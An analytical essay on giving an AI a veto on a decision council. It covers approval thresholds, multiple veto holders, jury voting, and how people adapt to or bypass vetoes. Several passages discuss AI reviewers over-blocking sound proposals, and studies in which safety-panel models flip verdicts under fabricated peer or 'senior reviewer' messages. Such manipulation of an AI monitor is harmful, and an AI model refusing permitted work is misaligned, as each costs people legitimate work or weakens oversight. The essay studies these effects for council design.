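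The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how these thresholds would affect each kind of error. The table keeps the trial size fixed, whereas Montazerhodjat and Lo also adjusted it.

| Threshold | Ineffective drugs approved, out of 100 | Effective drugs rejected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (best for prostate cancer) | 1.2 | 29 |
| 2.5% (standard) | 2.5 | 20 |
| 27.9% (best for pancreatic cancer) | 27.9 | 1.3 |

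If half of all candidate drugs work, moving from the standard threshold to the one for pancreatic cancer means approving 25 more ineffective drugs and 19 more effective ones. The change is worthwhile if rejecting an effective drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving an ineffective one.

The same method found the FDA's standard slightly too lax for prostate cancer, so the result does not prove that the agency is far too conservative, as the columnist in FEE claims. Regulators also have reasons for caution, since Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that drugs with severe side effects have reached patients in the United States and Europe even under current thresholds. Whether a standard is too strict also depends on whose losses count, because a dying patient may accept risks that a drug company fears being sued over. The study compares the harm of approving bad drugs with the harm of rejecting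 good ones, but it does not estimate how many people die from either.

Regulators can also influence which drugs companies develop. Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that higher approval rates for the most serious diseases would give companies an incentive to produce more innovative treatments.

If this reasoning applies to councils, an AI's threshold should depend on the problem a proposal is meant to solve. A reviewer that demands the same evidence for a new office supplier as for a repair to a failing dam will be too strict or too lenient with at least one of them.

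### When many people can refuse

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) examines what happens when several people can each keep others from using a resource. Its example is a car park beside a village with several owners. Each owner sells a permit of a different colour, and a driver needs one of every colour to park.

Suppose parking is worth 12 − 0.1*Q* dollars to each driver when *Q* cars use the car park, because crowding makes it less convenient. If parking were free, 120 cars would come and parking would be worth nothing to each driver. A single owner would charge $6, attract 60 cars and earn $360, the most the car park can be worth.

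If two owners charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cars is (12 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ 0.1. The first owner earns the most by charging (12 − *p*₂) ÷ 2, and the second by charging (12 − *p*₁) ÷ 2, so each charges $4. Drivers now pay $8, only 40 cars come, and the owners earn $320 between them. Each owner ignores that a higher price also drives away the other's customers. In general, *n* owners cut the number of cars from 120 to 120 ÷ (*n* + 1).

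| Owners who can refuse | Total price | Cars | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $8 | 40 | $320 |
| 5 | $10 | 20 | $200 |
| 11 | $11 | 10 | $110 |

Buchanan and Yoon apply the idea to an investor who wanted to build a resort in Sardinia but needed permits from several agencies. The closest equivalent on a council is a reviewer that attaches conditions to its approval. If five AI reviewers each ask for one more test, each request may seem reasonable, but together they may make the proposal not worth pursuing. This could be more wasteful than the car park, because the fees there at least go to the owners.

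The analogy fails in other ways. An AI reviewer doesn't earn money from each approval, and Buchanan and Yoon note that officials might not seek payment and might need a good reason to refuse. Every extra owner reduces use of the car park, but an extra veto holder can be redundant. The model also has no harmful drivers, so turning cars away when fewer than 60 are parked is always a loss, whereas a council's vetoes can prevent harm.

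Another difference is that the owners could bargain with each other and restore the full $360 by merging or agreeing on a joint price. Proposers can't pay an AI reviewer to change its decision, so a council would have to change its rules or the model to fix the problem.

### When false blocks are worth accepting

The best argument for a very strict veto is that some harms are irreversible. A company can reconsider a rejected proposal next year, but it can't recall a pathogen that has escaped from its laboratory. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's original restrictions. According to 凤凰网, a spokesperson said the company had deliberately blocked most questions about biology research because the model could help people carry out dangerous biological research.

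Suppose one bad decision could destroy the example company and, with it, 20 years of sound proposals, about 19,000 in all. Failing to block that decision would be about 19,000 times as bad as blocking one sound proposal. With five independent reviewers like the company's AI, the best rule would then be to let any one of them block, because that rule becomes best at a ratio of only 1,560.

The argument supports strictness only for proposals that could do such damage. If 10 of the company's 1,000 proposals could, wrongly blocking half of those 10 would stop at most five sound proposals a year, while blocking half of all sound proposals would stop 490. Extra strictness also helps only if it catches something that would otherwise get through, which it did not when Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 in the dual-use test. A wrong block can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies before an effective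 drug becomes available.

Strictness is easier to justify in a veto holder than in a chatbot. Someone with a dangerous request can take it from a model that refuses to one that doesn't, and RefusalBench found three models that refused only about 1% of the prompts every careful model should refuse. A proposer whose council requires the AI's approval can't lawfully take the proposal elsewhere. The lack of an alternative makes a wrong veto more harmful, but it also makes a correct one much more likely to prevent harm.

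## How other members vote once a veto exists

The figures for the example company assumed that its five directors keep voting as they did before the AI joined, but they might not. A director who knows that the AI can block a harmful proposal has less reason to study it closely or block it herself. Members who hear an objection before they vote may also simply adopt it. Game theory and laboratory experiments with people cover the incentives, and two experiments from 2026 measured how language models respond to the apparent opinions of their peers.

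### When a single vote decides

A member who cares only about the outcome should assume their vote will decide it, because otherwise the vote has no effect. On a five-person board with majority rule, a director's vote decides the outcome when the other four split two to two, which is weak evidence either way. Under unanimity, it does so only when the other four all approve, which is strong evidence that the proposal is sound.

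When any member can veto a proposal, each may become less willing to reject a bad one. Suppose a director on a board of five finds a worrying clause in a contract. If the other four have each read the contract and would reject it if it looked bad to them, her vote matters only if all four found nothing wrong. She may reasonably conclude that her worry is mistaken and approve the contract. But her colleagues may also have worries and approve for the same reason.

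### Twelve members who must all agree

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modeled this reasoning in juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. A juror's vote to convict corresponds to a council member's vote to approve a change, because conviction and approval both require unanimity. Convicting an innocent defendant is like approving a harmful proposal, and acquitting a guilty one is like blocking a sound proposal.

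Suppose a council of 12 receives equal numbers of sound and harmful proposals. Each member privately sees one piece of evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The members cannot talk to each other, and all 12 want to approve a proposal only if it is at least 90% likely to be sound.

Suppose every member votes on their own evidence, which theorists call sincere voting. A member with unfavourable evidence can change the outcome only if the other 11 have favourable evidence. Each favourable piece multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by four, and the unfavourable piece divides them by four, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. This member should approve despite their own evidence, so sincere voting is not stable.

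Approving regardless of the evidence is also unstable. If the other 11 members always approve, their votes contain no information, so a member with unfavourable evidence should think the proposal is only 20% likely to be sound, and should block it.

The equilibrium, in which no member could do better by changing only their own strategy, is in between. Members with favourable evidence always approve, and those with unfavourable evidence approve with some probability *s*. Each member then approves a sound proposal with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* and a harmful one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. A member with unfavourable evidence is willing to vote either way only if the odds, given that the other 11 approve, are exactly nine to one:

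¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]¹¹ = 9.

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.58, so members approve more than half the time when their own evidence is against the proposal.

| Rule | How members vote | Sound proposals blocked | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must approve | On their own evidence | 93% | Almost none |
| All 12 must approve | Strategically | 65% | 0.69% |
| Seven must approve | On their own evidence | 1.9% | 0.39% |

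Under unanimity, strategic voting passes some sound proposals that sincere voting would block, but it also lets some harmful ones through. If seven approvals are enough, sincere voting is stable, and the council makes fewer errors of both kinds. Adding members doesn't help a council that requires unanimity. As it grows, the share of sound proposals it blocks rises towards 70% and the share of harmful ones it approves towards 0.84%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that both error rates shrink towards zero as the council grows if the rule instead requires approval from a fixed fraction of members below 100%.

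### Discussion and second chances

The jury model leaves out discussion and treats any disagreement as an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that changing either assumption can reverse the result. If jurors can communicate, or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

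When mistrials are possible, an acquittal also has to be unanimous. A juror's vote is then pivotal in two situations, when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. These situations point to opposite verdicts, so the juror no longer has a clear reason to ignore their own impression. Discussion also helps, because jurors who want the same verdict have no reason to hide what they know. If the 12 council members first reported their evidence honestly, they could all approve whenever at least seven pieces were favourable. Unanimity would then produce the same low error rates as the seven-vote rule.

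A council that discusses proposals can therefore avoid much of the problem if its members share a goal and speak openly. The mistrial argument applies only if a blocked proposal gets another hearing. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these ideas on groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence favoured acquittal, roughly as the jury model predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the model does not predict. People do not follow the equilibrium exactly, and under unanimity one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction.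 Unanimity may therefore block more harmful proposals than the model implies, but also more of the sound ones.

### An ordinary "no" alongside the veto

Under unanimity, a member with slightly unfavourable evidence cannot express it without blocking the proposal. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) studied a rule that lets each member vote yes, vote no or veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

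This rule lets members match their vote to the strength of their evidence. If favourable and unfavourable evidence are equally strong, members can vote yes or no without using the veto, so the council decides as well as it would under majority rule. If one member's warning outweighs everything the others have seen, that member can veto.

If members share a goal, the best equilibrium under the new rule is at least as good as the best one under majority rule or unanimity. Members could copy any way of voting under majority rule by never using the veto, and any way of voting under unanimity by never using the ordinary "no". The way of voting that best serves their shared goal is always an equilibrium, since a member could gain by departing from it only if the whole group gained too. A council could still settle into a worse equilibrium, in which nobody uses the ordinary "no" and the rule works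 just like unanimity.

Some members may prefer the status quo whatever the evidence. In the model, they always veto, and the other members vote as if no such member existed, again because a vote matters only when nobody vetoes, which can happen only if the council has no such member. The veto may also make these opponents more honest. Under majority rule, they have a reason to exaggerate the evidence against a proposal to win over their colleagues, but with a veto they can report what they know and still block it.

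### A laboratory test with 864 students

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared the rules in 48 sessions with 18 students each at the University of Bonn. In each of 50 rounds, a computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar for each group of nine. Every member privately saw one ball from the jar, and the group then voted on the jar's colour without discussion. Everyone earned more if the group was right. Choosing blue was like approving a change, and choosing red was like keeping the status quo.

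In one version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour, so red and blue balls were equally good evidence. In another, 30% of the balls in the red jar were red, compared with 1% in the blue jar. One red ball should then have outweighed eight blue balls, because it was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar, while the eight blue balls together were only 16 times as likely to come from the blue jar.

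The table shows how often groups were wrong in the second half of each session. Even a group that used all nine balls perfectly would have been wrong 9.9% of the time with equal evidence and 6.3% with strong warnings.

| Rule | Wrong with equal evidence | Wrong with strong warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

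Majority rule with a veto did about as well as the better alternative in both versions. With equal evidence, it outperformed unanimity almost entirely because it approved more of the changes that deserved approval. With strong warnings, its error rate was slightly higher than unanimity's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The last row of the table shows how much the names of the options matter. In the relabelled version, students could choose "blue", "red" or "abstain". A vote for "red" was now a veto, and an abstention counted as an ordinary "no". Only the labels changed, but with equal evidence the error rate nearly tripled. Students with a red ball vetoed 28% of the time, compared with 2% when the button read "veto blue", and some vetoed even with a blue ball. At those rates, about two thirds of the groups with a blue jar would have had at least one veto.

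A council that asks its AI member to "approve or reject" and treats every rejection as a veto labels its options as the relabelled experiment did. It could instead let the model object without blocking, and describe blocking as a separate step for cases with specific, serious evidence. The students used the milder option when it had the obvious name, but no one has tested whether a refusal-trained model would do the same.

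### When one member blocks by training

In these theories, members adjust their votes to the rule and to each other. A refusal-trained model probably adjusts much less unless its instructions explain the rule, and it may object whenever the evidence passes its usual threshold. The other members can still adjust to the model.

Suppose one of the 12 members in the jury model is an AI that always blocks on unfavourable evidence, and the other 11 know this. The AI's approval is better evidence than a person's, because a person might have approved despite a bad sign. In equilibrium, the people approve 69% of the time on unfavourable evidence, up from 58%. The council blocks 60% of sound proposals instead of 65%, but approves 0.89% of harmful ones instead of 0.69%. By the members' own standard, the council does slightly better with the rigid AI member than without it.

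In a laboratory experiment under unanimity with equal evidence, 31% of students always vetoed when they had a red ball, and 41% never did. Bouton and colleagues suggest that some students voted sincerely and others compensated for them. If so, there were too many sincere voters for the others to offset, because the groups blocked more good changes than the theory predicted.

The example company's directors would have good reason to adjust in the same way. Its AI approves 95% of sound proposals and 20% of harmful ones, so it is 4.75 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as a harmful one. The directors' votes matter only when the AI approves, so the board should require evidence of harm 4.75 times as strong as before to block a proposal. In the bell-curve model, the board alone would then catch 34% of harmful proposals instead of 60%, and block 0.3% of sound ones instead of 2%.

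| | Board alone | AI veto, board votes as before | AI veto, board adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals approved, out of 20 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Sound proposals blocked, out of 980 | 20 | 68 | 52 |

The adjustment lets through about one extra harm a year and saves about 16 sound proposals. That is worthwhile if a missed harm is about six times as bad as a false block, as the board's original threshold implied. Directors who become less strict once an AI has a veto may therefore be using its approval sensibly.

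The directors would be wrong to relax this much if the AI's approval is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model objects to certain words and blocks 30% of sound proposals and 30% of harmful ones, its approval gives the directors no information about whether a proposal is harmful. Approval from Kimi K2.6 would give them little. It barely distinguished benign from dual-use prompts in the protein-design test, and a reviewer with its refusal rates would be only 1.8 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as a harmful one. Directors should also relax less if the AI tends to miss the same harms they do.

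### Checking less

Members may also put less work into each proposal because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can produce less security than planners expect, partly because each guard may shirk, expecting others to notice an intruder.

A director who relaxes her threshold for blocking proposals blocks fewer harmful ones and fewer sound ones. If she instead puts in less effort and stops reading the documents, she gets worse at telling the two apart, so she can miss more harms without blocking fewer sound proposals.

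Once the AI has a veto, directors have much less reason to read proposals carefully, because their reading takes as long as before but prevents only a fifth as much harm. Before the AI joined, the company's board stopped 12 harmful proposals a year. The AI now catches 80% of the same 12, so the board's work stops only the 2.4 a year that would otherwise get through.

Whether this makes the company less safe than it was without the AI depends on how good the AI is. If *b* is the board's original catch rate and *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the council catches fewer harms than the board once did if the board's catch rate falls below

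(*b* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

If the AI catches 80% of harmful proposals, the board does better than its original 60% even if the directors approve everything. But if the AI catches only 30%, the directors still need to catch about 43% to match the original rate. If their own catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, the board would approve more harmful proposals than it did before the AI had a veto. The danger is greatest when directors overestimate the AI, or when it is good at catching one kind of risk and they stop looking for others.

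Bouton and colleagues conclude that a veto's overall effect on members' effort is unclear. Members have less reason to gather information if somebody else is likely to veto whatever they find, but a member whose own veto could decide the matter has more reason to investigate. In a company where only the AI has a veto, the directors have less reason to gather information and no veto of their own to offset this.

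### A warning that spreads

One member's opinion can change another's vote even without incentives. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested how easily a warning spreads between models. Six open-weight models judged whether items from six datasets were unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after seeing messages attributed to six peers. All six peers gave the wrong answer in the main condition and abstained in the control. Hu and Qu wrote the messages, so the models never saw each other's real votes.

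One item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone but called it unsafe after the peers did.

The researchers flagged an item if at least four of the six models classified it as unsafe. The table shows how often this rule flagged harmless items.

| What the models saw | Average model's false-alarm rate | Panel's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
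| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. When five models flag everything and the sixth flags a quarter of the items, the average flag rate is 87.5%, but a four-vote majority flags every item. When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the panel's miss rate on those items rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%.

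Models that disagreed with their peers were much more likely to switch to "unsafe" than to "safe". On three of the datasets, Hu and Qu found that models switched to "unsafe" an average of 75.3% of the time when their peers gave that answer, and to "safe" 16.8% of the time when their peers gave that one, though both rates varied widely.

| Model | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
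| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 18.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | No cases | 0% |

OLMo had no cases in one column because it had already labelled every item unsafe when its peers abstained. The question also listed "yes, unsafe" as option A and "no, safe" as option B, so part of the asymmetry could come from a bias towards "yes" or towards the first option.

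These models are small. OpenAI's models varied just as much in a shorter test. After six wrong warnings, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict on every harmless item it had first called safe. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o mini did so on 78% to 95% of such items, GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20%, and GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%. An organisation can't tell from a model's release date how easily peers will sway the model.

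A claim of seniority could also make some models less cautious. When a "senior reviewer" declared a harmful item safe, the smaller Qwen model abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama abandoned 75.8%, while Mistral and OLMo abandoned none. Adding a department head's endorsement to a proposal may therefore keep some AI veto holders from blocking it.

This matters for councils that require more than one objection to block a proposal. In the earlier example with five independent AI reviewers, requiring two objections instead of one kept about 200 sound proposals a year from being blocked, because two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm by chance. If the second reviewer sees the first one's objection, the two are no longer independent, and one model's mistake could lead to both objections. When one of the six peers called a harmless item unsafe, the share of items on which the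 smaller Qwen model abandoned its "safe" verdict rose from 6% to 29%, and for Llama it rose from 44% to 78%.

### Agreement that nobody privately holds

Peers can change a model's vote without stating a verdict. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduced PHANTOM-BENCH, a set of 480 decisions in areas such as financial compliance, hiring and workplace safety. Four copies of a model each chose whether to let a case proceed, block it or defer it for review. They decided first in isolation, then after reading ambiguous comments that hinted at a wrong answer, and again after also seeing what the other copies had decided in isolation.

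In one case, a bank client wanted to move $5 million through several new anonymous digital wallets. The right answer was to defer. According to the comments, the client had supplied all required documents, and unusual patterns were natural in its line of business. These comments suggested that the group was comfortable with the transfer.

All nine models became less accurate after reading the comments. The table shows five of them.

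| Model | Correct in isolation | Correct after ambiguous comments | Correct after seeing the others' isolated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

In 47% of all decisions with the smaller Qwen model, at least three of the four copies were right in isolation but at most one was right after the comments. This was the highest rate for any model. The lowest was 10%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

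The hints favoured approval, blocking and review about equally often, so they could lead a model to drop a correct block or make a needless one. For six of the nine models, they did more damage than a plain statement that most of the other agents supported the wrong answer. One reason may be that the hints contained arguments as well as social cues, which Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge.

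The researchers also asked each copy what the others privately believed, and the models guessed wrong 56% to 77% of the time. But the researchers had written the comments themselves and attributed them to the other copies, whose real decisions usually differed from what the comments implied. A model that read the comments correctly would therefore often have guessed wrong. The experiment is better evidence that misleading comments worsen decisions than that models misjudge the other copies.

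Seeing the isolated decisions brought eight of the nine models back to within two percentage points of their original accuracy. None of the eight was noticeably more accurate than it had been alone, as expected of copies that share most of their errors. Some of the recovery may be imitation, since the copies were usually right the first time. Llama became even less accurate, so revealing earlier votes does not reliably restore accuracy in every model.

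### Voting before discussion

Discussion lets members pool their evidence, as in Coughlan's argument, but it also exposes them to each other's mistakes. A council can keep most of the benefit of discussion if members submit their votes and reasons privately, the chair reveals them all at once, and the members then discuss them and vote again. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recommend preserving private first judgements and making disagreement visible. Hu and Qu suggest keeping each model's context separate, or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the models see shared material, although they tested neither remedy. Telling the smaller Qwen model to think for itself reversed only 44% of its changed verdicts.

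An AI member needs slightly different treatment from a person. Asking for a tentative answer increased omission bias in the OMIT experiments, so a council should not take a model's first impression and then continue the same conversation. The AI's private vote could be final unless the discussion turns up a new fact. The council could then start a fresh copy of the model to judge the proposal with that fact in the file, but without the earlier answer or anyone's opinion. No experiment has tested this procedure, but it removes the peer messages that caused the damage in both studies.

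Private voting records what each director thought before hearing from anyone else, including on proposals the AI later blocked. It does not stop directors from relying on the AI, because they still know that their votes matter only if it approves. But if they begin privately approving harmful proposals of a kind they used to reject, the company can see that they are checking less, even while the AI is still blocking those proposals.

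## How people route around a veto

Proposers can also respond to a veto, either by adaptation, which means changing the proposal until the veto holder accepts it, or by a bypass, which means getting the decision made without the veto holder's review. Suppose an AI reviewer blocks a contract with an untested supplier. If the buyer adds an inspection clause and resubmits the contract, the veto has probably worked as intended. If the buyer has a subsidiary sign the original contract instead, the company runs the same risk without any review. Both responses reduce the number of recorded vetoes, so a drop in that number is not evidence that the AI has made the council's decisions safer.

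### Trimming a proposal until it passes

The standard account of how people adapt to a veto is the agenda-setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal (1978) introduced in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. As on the lake council, the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, choosing the level nearest their own ideal that the veto holder will accept. Cameron and McCarty (2004) apply the model to bargaining between the US Congress and the president in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*.

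Nobody casts a veto in this model, because a proposer who knows the limit stays within it. The veto still changes the outcome. For example, the lake council member whose ideal was 10 offered just under 2 to satisfy the AI. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes doesn't show how much power a veto holder has. An AI that has blocked nothing for a year may be redundant, or it may have influenced every proposal the council saw. A company could find out by comparing its current proposals with those from before the AI joined.

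Vetoes happen when proposers misjudge what the AI will accept. Suppose a member whose ideal is 10 centimetres does not know whether the AI's ideal is 2.5 or 6. A strict AI with an ideal of 2.5 would accept anything below 5, and a lenient one with an ideal of 6 would accept anything below 12. A proposal just under 5 is sure to pass, but it leaves the lake about 5 centimetres short of what the proposer wants. A proposal of 10 gets the proposer the ideal level if the AI is lenient, but a strict AI would veto it and the lake would stay as it is. The proposer should ask for 10 if the chance of a strict AI is below 50%.

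The chance to try again encourages proposers to ask for more. Suppose the council has a 60% chance of dropping the subject after a veto, and otherwise the proposer can come back with an offer just under 5. Asking for 10 is then worthwhile if the chance of a strict AI is below 62.5%. A lenient veto holder may also pose as a strict one. It could accept 10, which is 4 centimetres from its ideal, or block it in the hope of getting 5, which is 1 centimetre away. If it expects the proposer to make that concession, blocking is the better choice when the chance that the council drops the subject is below 60%. An AI that judges each proposal afresh, with no memory of earlier votes, has little reason to bluff like this, so its vetoes may show what it would accept more reliably than a president's do.

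Presidents seem to win concessions this way. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* analysed how presidents used threats and vetoes against a hostile Congress, and Cameron and McCarty report that data on threats from Truman to Clinton strongly support the theory. Another study they review found that the veto gave presidents a lot of power when they wanted to cut a budget but much less when they wanted to increase one. Similarly, a cautious AI could limit a risky programme but could not make a council spend more on safety.

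Some proposers want their proposal to be vetoed. Groseclose and McCarty modelled a Congress that sends the president a bill it expects him to reject, because rejecting it makes him look extreme to voters. They found that presidents' approval ratings tend to fall after vetoes. Staff who want to get rid of an AI reviewer could likewise gain from submitting proposals that it would look unreasonable for rejecting, so a company should not judge the AI only by its most notorious refusals.

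Adaptation requires a version of the proposal that both sides can accept. Such a version usually exists when the AI objects to an outcome. For example, a smaller rise in the lake carries less risk of flooding. But an AI that objects to any use of explosives will not accept a smaller explosion, so the engineers need a different method. Adaptation is even harder after a refusal without reasons, because the proposer does not know what to change. Adaptation can also be wasteful, as when the lake rises by 2 centimetres although 10 would have been safe. It can also be empty, when a proposer changes the description of a plan but not its effects.

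### Avoiding the review

People who cannot find a version the veto holder will accept have to give up or get around the veto. They can take the decision to another body, as the French government did when Mitterrand refused to sign measures as ordinances and it passed them through parliament instead. They can reclassify the decision, for instance by calling a product change "maintenance" if maintenance needs no approval. They can also act under emergency powers and have the decision reviewed afterwards.

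People can also replace the veto holder or abolish its veto. Until the early 1990s, IBM let any department head block a company-wide strategy by declaring "non-concur". These disputes went up the hierarchy and often took months to settle. A new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, ended the practice.

An AI is easier to remove than a department head. A company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without anyone losing a job, and the directors may never hear about it. Sometimes people can bypass the veto just by changing a setting, as when software developers switch off the permission prompts in their coding tools.

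### The Polish parliament and the single objection

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session of the Sejm, its parliament, and cancel everything the session had passed. This right, the *liberum veto*, grew out of a custom of unanimity that protected the districts the deputies represented. A deputy used it in 1652 to stop the Sejm from extending a session, and in 1669 another ended a Sejm before it had finished its work. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Foreign powers, chiefly Russia and Prussia, bribed deputies to block reforms.

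Mindaugas Šapoka's *Liberum veto*, on ldkistorija.lt, describes some crude ways around the veto. When a deputy objected and walked out, the majority would search the city for him and even post guards at the gates to keep him from leaving. The Sejm could also pretend not to hear an objection from the back of the hall, where the deputies from Minsk sat. When a Sejm broke up, local assemblies made the most urgent decisions.

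The lawful way around the veto was to form a confederation, an association of nobles with a particular cause. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority, so one objection could not stop it. The idea that such a Sejm could continue despite objections gained acceptance between 1733 and 1744, according to Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler's *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century*. ldkistorija.lt's *A century of confederations* reports that nobles formed ten confederations of various kinds during the nearly 31-year reign of the last king, Stanisław August Poniatowski, which began in 1764.

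Majority voting allowed both reform and the surrender of territory. The confederation formed before the Sejm of 1773 gave legal force to the first partition, in which Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken part of the country. The confederation formed in 1788 adopted the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the *liberum veto*. The constitution's supporters changed the agenda without notice while many opponents were away, according to *Constitution and Reform in Eighteenth-Century Poland*. The Speaker told opponents who complained that "all formalities must be suspended". Russia invaded in 1792. A confederated Sejm at Grodno ratified a second partition under duress in 1793, and the state disappeared in 1795.

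Many historians regard the *liberum veto* as a major cause of that collapse. Šapoka doubts that abolishing it earlier would have saved the state, and *Constitution and Reform in Eighteenth-Century Poland* argues that the veto survived only because foreign powers guaranteed it by treaty. The Polish record is therefore uncertain evidence about how much damage a veto does, but clearer evidence about bypasses, because reformers and the partitioning powers used the same procedure to avoid the veto.

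### The General Assembly and the Security Council

A Soviet boycott let the UN Security Council act on Korea, but it ended in August 1950, and the Soviet Union could then veto further resolutions. On 3 November, the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto, adopted *Uniting for peace* (1950) by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Under this resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force. Permanent members cannot veto the call for an emergency session, which can come from any nine Council members (originally seven) or a majority of UN members, according to *Uniting for Peace* (2014), an article by a former UN deputy legal counsel.

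The first emergency session followed in 1956, when Britain and France, which were fighting Egypt, blocked the Council from acting on the Suez Crisis. The session ran from 1 to 10 November and created a UN force to stand between the armies. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council called another session by 11 votes to 1, with only Russia voting against. On 2 March, the Assembly deplored the invasion and demanded a full withdrawal, but Russia stayed because such resolutions are only recommendations, which the Assembly cannot enforce.

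Scharf's *Power Shift* describes the Uniting for Peace procedure as "designed to end-run a Security Council veto" and sees its use in 2022 as part of a shift in power towards the General Assembly. However, people sometimes bypass a veto unofficially even when an official route exists. *Uniting for Peace*, a German review of the resolution's first 50 years, notes that the NATO states did not seek the Assembly's authority for their air campaign against Yugoslavia during the Kosovo crisis.

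The Assembly may also need to bypass a veto to keep an existing arrangement. The Council has to renew its peacekeeping missions periodically, so a veto can end one, as happened to the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* finds precedents for three ways the Assembly could respond.

### Warnings that doctors click past

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses that are too high for weak kidneys. These alerts are weaker than a veto, because a doctor can usually dismiss one by choosing a reason from a list. They are evidence of what people do when they can bypass a warning in a few seconds.

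*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) covered three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. Across all the alert types assessed, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. An earlier outpatient study, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), covered about 157,000 alerts. Staff overrode 52.6% of them, and 53% of the overrides were appropriate, so out of every 100 alerts, staff rightly dismissed about 28 and wrongly dismissed about 25.

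Obeying every alert would therefore have been a mistake, but the staff were not good at choosing which ones to ignore. In the outpatient study, they overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. A likely explanation is that people who see many false alarms stop reading closely and then dismiss correct warnings as readily as mistaken ones.

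*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts and found that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of the appropriate ones.

### When avoiding review pays

A proposer has a reason to bypass a council when the expected loss from a block exceeds the cost of avoiding review:

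*bV* > *K*.

Here *b* is the chance that the council blocks the proposal, *V* is what the proposal is worth to the person making it, and *K* is the burden of avoiding review, including the risk of punishment. For people who are confident their proposals are sound, *b* is the council's false-block rate. They have a reason to bypass review whenever *V* is greater than *K* ÷ *b*, so a higher false-block rate gives more people a reason to do it.

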